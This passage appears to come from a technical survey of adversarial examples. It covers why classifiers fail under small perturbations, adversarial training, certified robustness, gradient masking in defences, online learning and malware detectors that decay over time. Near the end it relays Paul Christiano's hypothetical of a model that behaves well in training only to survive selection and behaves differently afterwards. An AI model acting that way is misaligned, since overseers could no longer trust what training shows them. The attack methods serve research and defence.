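Unlike the hospital markers on the X-rays, these patterns still work on new photographs, so an ordinary test does not reveal a problem. Separately trained networks are likely to learn the same patterns, which could explain why attacks transfer between them. Of five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often by attacks designed for the original network.

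The best reply came from Preetum Nakkiran, who in 2019 built attacks that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on these attacks learned almost nothing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Networks trained on ordinary attacks scored 62.0 and 33.4 per cent in the two versions, while those trained on attacks like Nakkiran's scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent. Attacks like his exploit a flaw in a single network. Random cropping, small rotations and similar changes restored the original answer for about 86 per cent of these attacks but under 5 per cent of ordinary ones.

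Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common these flaws are in ordinary attacks. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and checked whether each successful attack also changed the copies' average output. The last column gives the share of attacks that barely changed that average.

| Largest change per colour value | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks specific to one network |
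|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The shares depend on the cut-off for "barely", and a stricter cut-off lowers the first figure to 23.1 per cent. Flaws specific to individual networks therefore matter for the smallest attacks, while at the usual limit of 8/255 nearly all successful attacks exploit something the copies share. This could be a pattern in the data, but the copies also share an architecture and a training procedure.

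### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) suggests that small deliberate changes can defeat accurate models because the models were trained on too few examples. The paper studies two classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single example from the first class uses that example's feature values as weights. New inputs from the first class then score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the learner is almost never wrong.

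An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5, a tenth of its standard deviation, lowers the score by about 20,000 and makes the answer wrong nearly every time. This works because the weights are mostly noise from the one training example, and the attacker can align the changes with that noise. If the learner averages 100 examples, the noise in the weights shrinks tenfold. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and the answer stays right.

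*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) explains that in this model, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Going from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture to the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet input would multiply the requirement by seven.

In Schmidt's example, more ordinary data removes the weakness, but according to Ilyas and colleagues, even a learner with unlimited data would use fragile patterns, because they reduce the average loss. The relabelling experiment supports Ilyas and colleagues, since patterns that were only sampling noise would not help on new test photographs. But a shortage of examples could still make the robust patterns harder to learn.

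### Errors close to every point

In high-dimensional space, almost every input can lie close to one that a model misclassifies, even if the model makes very few errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, trained models to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. Some models misclassified fewer than one in 10 million random points, yet most points were still close to a misclassified one.

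This follows from the geometry of spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. If a model's errors form a cap covering one ten-millionth of the surface, the cap starts 5.2 standard deviations from the middle, at 0.23. At least half of all points therefore lie within about 0.23 of an error, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart. Errors covering the same area in a different shape would be at least as close to half of the points. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for this task, a model can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors.

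*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument to images with random noise. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 3,072 colour values makes a classifier wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the class boundary near the image is flat, it lies 2.33 standard deviations away, or 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 5.5, so a change aimed straight at the boundary can be 24 times smaller and still cause an error. Cutting the error rate under noise to one in a million would only double the distance to the boundary.

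Salvatore and colleagues reply that the number of input values cannot be the critical factor, because the networks they compared all take 3,072 values, yet their robust accuracy ranges from zero to above 70 per cent. They also estimate that photographs of one class vary in only about 20 independent directions, so real images may be much less vulnerable to small changes than points spread over a sphere.

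### Models too small to be smooth

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proposed another explanation in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They consider models with $p$ parameters that fit $n$ noisily labelled examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the true rule would. For a broad class of data and models, the steepest slope must then be at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

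About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input. A model that fits the examples with far fewer than $nd$ parameters has steep slopes, where a small change to the input can move the output a long way.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The fragile network at the start of this section has about 36 million parameters. Ignoring constants, the bound requires its slope to be only about twice that of a smooth fit, which could hardly explain a robust accuracy of zero. The theorem gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit, but ordinary training may produce a steep model even when it has enough parameters for a smooth one.

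### Evidence from inside the networks

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) proposes a more recent explanation for this vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for "ship" partly overlaps with the one for "car" and partly opposes the one for "truck", adding faint evidence of a ship to an image of a truck can make the network classify it as a car.

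In a small artificial task, the best attack could be calculated from these overlaps. The attacks that gradient descent found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical directions. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. Only 5 per cent of attacks transferred when the training data left networks free to arrange their concepts differently, compared with 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced similar arrangements.

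The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted the side effects of attacks with a correlation of 0.89 when the network compressed ten classes into two dimensions. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, so something else must have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause.

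Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, changing superposition changed robustness and vice versa. In a standard image network, they report only that training for robustness changed superposition, which does not show that superposition caused the network's vulnerability.

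Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until the network gave, say, "cat" a probability of 90 per cent, then repeated this many times. To count the directions in which the resulting images varied, they used the formula for effective sample size, with the variances replacing the weights. The count for the fragile network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller counts, down to about 250.

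If the images a network labels "cat" fill almost the whole space of images, every image of a dog is close to one of them. But the method may itself create part of the correlation between the number of directions in which these images vary and the network's fragility. The search starts from noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network it stops almost at once, so the images it finds still vary in every direction. The large number of directions may be another measure of fragility more than an explanation of it.

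### Support vector machines and boosted trees

The search for the most damaging change applies to essentially all machine learning, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) note in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. A linear support vector machine, which places a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, is simply another case of the cat calculation. A non-linear one scores an input by its similarity $k$ to stored training examples:

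$$s(x) = b + \sum_i a_i y_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

The usual similarity functions are smooth, so the attacker can compute a gradient and use it to move a malicious input towards the stored harmless ones. Battista Biggio and colleagues did this against support vector machines and neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). In one task, the models had to detect malicious PDF files from the keywords in them. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing any might break the file, but still evaded the detectors easily.

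Boosted trees, the most common type of model in British finance in 2024, have no useful gradient, because their output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps. Suppose 60 trees in a fraud model split on the payment amount at thresholds between £480 and £500, and each adds 0.03 to the log-odds of fraud when the amount is above its threshold. Cutting a payment from £501 to £479 removes 1.8 from the log-odds, which could lower the fraud probability from 62 to 21 per cent.

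Attackers can search the thresholds in a tree-based model directly. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), Alex Kantchelian, J. D. Tygar and Anthony Joseph turned this search into an optimisation problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. On handwritten digits, they found both boosted trees and random forests, which average many separately trained trees, extremely easy to evade. Payment records have far fewer inputs than images, so tiny changes have less chance to add up. In a linear model with 20 inputs, a change aligned with the model's weights is only about 4.5 times as effective as a random one. But the changes do not have to be invisible, so a thief can substantially alter the amount, time and merchant.

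### Labels, average loss and untrained networks

Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability a fundamental consequence of supervised learning, but they attribute it mainly to minimising the average loss, which favours any pattern that helps predict the labels, however fragile. The training pictures also matter. When the researchers edited them to keep mainly the patterns that a robust network used, ordinary training produced a more robust model. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy against perturbations of size 3/255 rose from 3.7 to 42.2 per cent, but at 8/255 it was still only 2.0 per cent.

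Removing class labels does not seem to be enough to prevent errors on altered images. If labels were the main cause, models that learn without a fixed list of classes should do much better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model, which learned how the digits themselves were distributed, and it misclassified 0.88 per cent of ordinary digits and 97.5 per cent of altered ones. Salvatore and colleagues found that the classes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, also fill most of the space of images.

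Schmidt's explanation attributes the vulnerability to the fixed training sample, whereas linearity, high-dimensional geometry, superposition and limited size could affect functions learned in any way, including a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Two theoretical papers, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), address networks with random weights, where there are no labels or training loss. A random network has no right answers, so an adversarial example here is only a small input change that flips its output. Training could in principle remove this sensitivity, but ordinary training barely penalizes it.

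### Human vision

People also learn to classify images, and they usually see nothing wrong with the altered photographs, which shows that vision can be both accurate and fairly robust. But human vision is not completely immune. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images altered to fool several networks at once, each for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong class. Such a brief glance may leave too little time for later stages of visual processing to correct a first impression.

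More time does not remove the effect entirely. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. This effect is much weaker than turning a confident "dog" into a confident "cat", but it suggests that people respond slightly to some of the patterns that networks rely on. The comparison with networks still favours people, because the researchers used networks to design the changes. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so nobody knows how well people would withstand an attack designed for them.

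## Training and certifying models against adversarial inputs

Ordinary training barely penalises a model for being sensitive to small changes, because the loss on each example depends only on the input as recorded. A developer can replace that loss with the largest loss that any allowed change could cause:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

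This is the training-sample version of the robust risk. The sample and its labels are still fixed, and the objective is still an average, but each example now contributes its worst-case loss.

For a linear model, the worst change moves the score by exactly the size of the allowed change times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier cat example, this lowers a cat's score by 2.0, so a cat photograph with a score of +1 incurs the loss for a score of −1. With the logistic loss, that raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31. Every weight adds to the shift in score, so a weight is worth keeping only if its pixel carries more evidence than the attacker can fake. Training on these worst cases therefore shrinks the weights on many faint clues that ordinary training would use.

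### The algorithm and its cost

Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large deep network. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues described it, searches for it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give typical settings for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per colour value. One training step goes like this:

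1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Ten times over, move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut the total change back to the limit where it exceeds it.
3. Compute how the loss on the altered images depends on the weights, and update the weights once.

The update in step 3 treats the altered images as fixed. A theorem from optimisation justifies this if the search found the worst change, but ten search steps may not find it. The update changes the weights, which makes the altered images useless, so the next training step starts a new search.

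Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A search with a single large step would avoid most of the extra computation, but the training can then collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with the fast gradient sign method had a robust accuracy of 61.58 per cent when the limit was 4/255. At 16/255 it was 0.00 per cent, although the networks still classified 74.61 per cent of unaltered images correctly. These networks resist the single-step search, but a longer search finds an error for every image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks reached 50.44 per cent accuracy in one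 strong test, against 50.51 per cent for a multi-step method.

Longer training can also reduce robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network whose robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell significantly as training continued. This pattern, called robust overfitting, is consistent with Schmidt's argument that robust accuracy needs more examples than ordinary accuracy does. The best results since 2020 have depended heavily on extra training images, many of them made by image generators.

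### The loss of ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, where every robust model could be matched with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact architecture match and a perturbation limit of 8/255. These averages are rough because the ordinary models' accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes.

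Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its ordinary accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which it must. Suppose one strong feature gives the right class 95 per cent of the time, and 10,000 weak features each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features then averages 300 for the first class and −300 for the second, with a standard deviation of 100, so a model that uses the sum errs about once in 700 cases. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can swap the two averages, which makes the model almost always wrong. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task any model with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy has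 a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. More training data does not remove this limit, because it follows from the distribution the data are drawn from.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* that real photographs are not like this. In CIFAR-10, any two pictures from different classes differ in at least one colour value by about a fifth of the range or more. Changing both pictures by 8/255 could close less than a third of that gap. So there is a rule that correctly classifies every picture in the collection and every version of it changed by up to 8/255. But this does not show that a learner could find the rule from 50,000 examples.

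Experiments with extra data suggest that much of the observed loss of ordinary accuracy comes from a shortage of training data. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in adversarial training (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). With real images only, their transformer scored 77.16 per cent on unaltered images and 56.85 per cent on attacked ones. With 90 per cent generated images, it scored 94.40 and 73.77 per cent. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other networks would probably gain less. On simpler tasks, the loss can disappear. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph hardened their boosted trees for handwritten digits by adding, in each round of boosting, examples that evaded the model, and reported no loss of ordinary accuracy.

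Developers who accept some loss can try to choose how much. The TRADES method, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, uses the loss

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \text{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the largest shift in the predicted probabilities (KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). A larger $\beta$ is meant to increase robustness while lowering ordinary accuracy. But when Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21 to 93.07 per cent, and robust accuracy also fell, from 71.22 to 70.69 per cent. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which tests its own remedy against nine others from the past five years, treats the trade-off as an open problem.

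### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, three of which use the model's gradients and one of which uses only its outputs. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. On the leaderboard in late 2020, an ordinary network scored 0.00 per cent on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes limited to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 44.04 per cent, and the top model scored 65.87 per cent.

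Bunzel lists the top entries as of July 2026:

| | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ImageNet, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the top model | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Its accuracy on unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Accuracy of the best ordinary model | 99.5% | 91.0% |

An attack therefore lowers the accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 model by 18 percentage points and that of the top ImageNet model by 17. Attacks on ImageNet may change each pixel only half as much, so the smaller drop does not mean that larger photographs are easier to protect. The newest entry dates from 2024, and better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

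These numbers also depend strongly on the perturbation limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network given ten-step adversarial training reached 46.95 per cent accuracy on adversarial inputs at a limit of 8/255. At 32/255, an eighth of the pixel range, accuracy was 11.48 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes.

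### How far scale can go

If a shortage of data holds robust accuracy down, then larger models and more images should raise it. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying realism, and fitted the loss with

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data set grow, while $E$ remains however large they get. $B$ and $E$ are both larger when the generated pictures are less realistic. The fit suggested that earlier leaders had used networks too large for their data. Following its advice, the team reached 73.71 per cent, about 3 points above the previous best, with a training run of more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

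Extending the curve further predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Getting close to that ceiling would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the best model used. Bartoldson and colleagues convert this to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Both the ceiling and the compute estimate are rough, because they extend the curve far beyond the models trained, none of which exceeded 74 per cent. Better algorithms could also change the curve. Even so, the estimate suggests that scaling alone is an unpromising route.

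To find out what causes the ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. They recognised about 64 per cent of them. If people would get all the other attacked pictures right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46 per cent. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had drawn in something that looked like another class. Robust accuracy is usually calculated on the assumption that no allowed change affects the right answer, but this is sometimes false for these tiny pictures at a limit of 8/255. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's accuracy to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

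The sample of three colleagues is small. The attack targeted the network, so the study does not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. The match between the two figures of about 90 per cent may also be partly coincidence. Other researchers have found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the share of invalid pictures could well change as models improve.

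Progress since that study has been slow. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached 74.97 per cent, with a higher ordinary accuracy of 95.76 per cent. The top entry in Bunzel's list reached 75.28 per cent, 1.6 points above Bartoldson's result. It adds a step that suppresses small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network.

### Randomised smoothing

A model that scores well under attack has withstood only the attacks tried so far, whereas a certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer. Exact proofs are feasible for small networks, but the main method for ImageNet-sized ones is randomised smoothing, developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). This method adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

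Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, $p_A$ the probability of the most common class under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is about 1.16.

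The same 2.33 standard deviations appeared in the earlier calculation about noisy images, which assumed a flat boundary between classes. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so an attacker must move the input at least that far to change the majority answer, whatever the shape of the network's real boundary.

In practice, $p_A$ has to be estimated. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", a cautious lower limit for $p_A$ is about 0.989, and the radius shrinks to 1.15. The certificate then has a small chance of being false, typically set at 0.1 per cent. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9 with this much noise. More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture. In Cohen's tests on ImageNet, a network with $\sigma = 0.25$ was right on 67 per cent of unaltered images and provably right within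 a radius of 0.5 on 49 per cent. With $\sigma = 1$, it was right on only 44 per cent of unaltered images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) later used an image generator to remove the noise before classification, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71 per cent.

A radius of 1.16 is small. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 1.73, which the certificate does not cover. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture alters each value by less than one level out of 255, while RobustBench allows four. Rotating the picture slightly or shifting it sideways usually produces a far longer change.

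The certificate guarantees that the answer is constant, but not that it is correct. A smoothed classifier of cats and dogs could label a photograph of a fish as a cat and have a valid certificate for that label.

### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

The 2020 leaderboard also contained four published defences that classified around 90 per cent of unaltered images correctly but had robust accuracies between 0.00 and 1.35 per cent. The researchers who proposed them must have used tests that were too weak.

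The attack often fails because the gradient is useless. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before passing it to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero and projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point. The measured robust accuracy is then close to the ordinary accuracy, even though damaging changes still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, then apply the resulting change to the real system. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Researchers call these problems gradient masking, which can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on ballot images, which were so confident that limited numerical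 precision rounded the gradient to zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training held up. The results showed the need to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. By 2020 many researchers were doing so, but not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, most of which their own inventors had tested with adaptive attacks. A research team has little incentive to keep searching for attacks once its defence seems to work, and a single overlooked attack is enough to make the reported accuracy wrong.

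AutoAttack removes some of that discretion by applying the same attacks to every model. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found the published accuracy more than 10 points too high. Even 50 steps of projected gradient descent can overstate robustness. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31 per cent against that attack but 42.43 per cent against AutoAttack. Because a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every new design, RobustBench restricts which models it lists and accepts adaptive tests from outside contributors. Its maintainers write that after more than 3,000 papers it is still unclear which approaches really work.

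A reader can catch some faulty tests by checking whether the results are consistent. Giving an attack more search steps should never raise the model's accuracy, and allowing a large enough change to the input should bring accuracy close to zero. An attack with access only to the model's outputs should do no better than one with full access. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) used that last check to find masked gradients in two rival defences. A result in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) also looks inconsistent, and therefore unreliable. Its classifier, built on the frozen features of an image generator, scored 44.38 per cent against one of AutoAttack's components but 56 per cent against the whole set, which should be at least as hard to withstand. The classifier adds random noise to its input, which may have interfered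 with the attack.

### Changes outside the threat model

Adversarial training protects against the changes covered by its inner search, but usually much less against others. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on the MultiRobustBench benchmark against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* reports that accuracy under the worst of these attacks was below random guessing. Some of the strengths may have been severe, so the result is weak evidence about mild changes, but it shows how much a single leaderboard figure leaves out. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that small rotations and shifts also fool leading models. Changing only the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 pictures can push a network's accuracy below 10 per cent.

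A developer can add such changes to $S$, but doing so may weaken the model's protection against the changes already there. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that, for a simple statistical task, a model cannot withstand two kinds of change at once, although it could withstand either alone. The developer also has to think of each change in advance. For a fraud model, that means listing the ways thieves might disguise a payment before they try them.

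Adversarial training helps with only some of the unintended changes that weather, cameras and unfamiliar settings produce. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that it made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred pictures but less accurate on pictures with fog or altered contrast. Noise changes neighbouring pixels in different directions, as most attacks on ordinary networks do. Fog changes large areas smoothly, and a network that has stopped using fine detail because of adversarial training may depend more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

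Larger natural shifts are even further outside the range of changes the inner search covers. A photograph of a chair lying on its side differs from every upright chair in the training data by much more than 8/255 per colour value, so requiring the right answer for images that close to each upright chair adds no information about the chair on its side. The adversarially trained models in Taori and colleagues' comparison had little or no effective robustness on newly collected photographs such as those in ObjectNet.

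## Continuing to learn after release, when opponents adapt

Adversarial training still leaves the model frozen after release, which is the fourth property of the supervised set-up. A developer can instead let the model keep learning from new labelled cases, which also enlarges the training sample. But people still have to supply the right answers for as long as the system runs.

### Counting mistakes on any sequence

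In online supervised learning, a model receives one payment at a time, gives an answer, is told the right answer and updates itself. Blum (2025), in the lecture *Online learning*, asks what can still be proved without assuming that the data come from a fixed distribution. One possible guarantee is a limit on the total number of mistakes that holds for every sequence of payments, even if an opponent picks each payment after seeing the model's earlier answers.

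Suppose one of the card company's million candidate rules is right about every payment. For each payment, the halving algorithm takes a vote among the rules that have made no errors so far and gives the majority's answer. When the true label arrives, the algorithm deletes every rule that voted wrongly. If the majority was wrong, at least half of the remaining rules disappear. The perfect rule always survives, so after $M$ mistakes

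$$1 \le \frac{|H|}{2^M}, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad M \le \log_2 |H|$$

For a million rules, $\log_2 |H|$ is about 19.9, so the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many payments it classifies.

Some infinite sets of rules have no such limit. Suppose every rule calls a payment fraudulent if it exceeds some cut-off between £0 and £1,000. An opponent can try a payment of £500, then keep trying the middle of the remaining range of possible cut-offs. If cut-offs are whole pence, the company makes at most 16 mistakes. If they can be any real number, the opponent can cause mistakes forever, although a single cut-off is very easy to learn from i.i.d. data. The best limit that any deterministic learner can achieve equals a number called the Littlestone dimension, a result from 1988. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and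 colleagues, 2022) extends this result to learners that randomise.

In practice, no candidate is right about every payment. The weighted majority algorithm therefore halves a rule's weight after each error instead of deleting the rule. Each mistake by the weighted vote removes at least a quarter of the total weight, while a rule with $m$ errors keeps a weight of $2^{-m}$. If the best rule makes $m$ errors, then

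$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 |H|}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.4\,(m + \log_2 |H|)$$

If the best of a million rules makes 100 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 288. But if thieves change their methods every few months, even the best fixed rule will make many mistakes, so $m$ and the limit both rise.

These limits also apply only if someone identifies the mistakes. If the company checks a random 1 per cent of its decisions and updates the halving algorithm only after a check, at most 19 of the checked decisions can be wrong. On average, the company checks only one in 100 wrong decisions, so the expected total number of wrong decisions is at most 1,900. Checking 10 per cent would reduce that maximum to 190.

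### When the mistakes happen

In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that a limit on the number of errors a learner makes does not restrict when it makes them. He observes that some features of a task will be missing from any training data. The learner's ignorance of these features does no harm until they appear, but they may appear at the worst possible moment. If developers freeze the model after a month of training, it may repeat the same error indefinitely, so the limit on the number of errors no longer holds either.

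He considers three responses. Developers could abandon supervised learning, but they would lose a method that works extremely well in practice. They could try to understand it well enough to control when errors occur, but he doubts that researchers are close to this, or that the statements they would need to prove are even true. He prefers to build systems that can tolerate a small number of errors at the worst possible times, because this requires the least from the learning algorithm.

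Christiano gives an example of an error that random checks rarely find. Someone asks a model whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, they ask the same question about each half of the range and test whether the three answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random and repeat the procedure until only one number is left, and check that number by hand. If the model wrongly believes that 1 is prime, its answer for the full range is wrong, but all its answers are consistent with one another. The check exposes the error only if it ends at the number 1, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening. Christiano concludes that overseers need a way to direct feedback to the cases most likely to be surprising.

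He also describes a case he calls outlandish, in which a model does well in training only because that is how it survives selection, and behaves differently once the selection stops. Fraud is a more ordinary reason to expect errors at bad times, because a fraudster who finds a weakness using £5 payments can wait to exploit it on a large payment.

A company cannot tolerate a few errors if the first one is irreversible. A limit of 19 missed frauds allows a loss of £760 if each costs £40, but £95 million if each could be an unrecoverable £5 million transfer. *Online learning 3*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that standard online methods often lose more than the best available choice would, by an amount proportional to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. More learning cannot undo the first disaster, so the company has to limit what one decision can cost, for example by holding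 large transfers until a person approves them.

### Malware detectors tested in time order

Malware is well suited to measuring what happens to a frozen model, because app collections record when each app appeared. Researchers had reported scores of up to 0.99 for malware detectors on F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that faulty tests had inflated such results. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the paper under the same title, testing two well-known detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 per cent of them malicious. The detectors were Drebin, a linear support vector machine, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

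When the researchers mixed all the years together and held back a tenth of the apps at a time for testing, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from later years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. Mixing the years puts variants of almost every malware family in the training data, including families that a detector in use would not yet have seen. The table gives the average monthly F1 in each test year.

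| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Most of the decline came from missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin averaged 75 per cent precision and 39 per cent recall. An unrealistic mix of apps can hide the problem. When Kan and colleagues kept the time order but trained and tested on collections that were 90 per cent malware, the scores rose to 0.80 and 0.84, partly because there were fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake.

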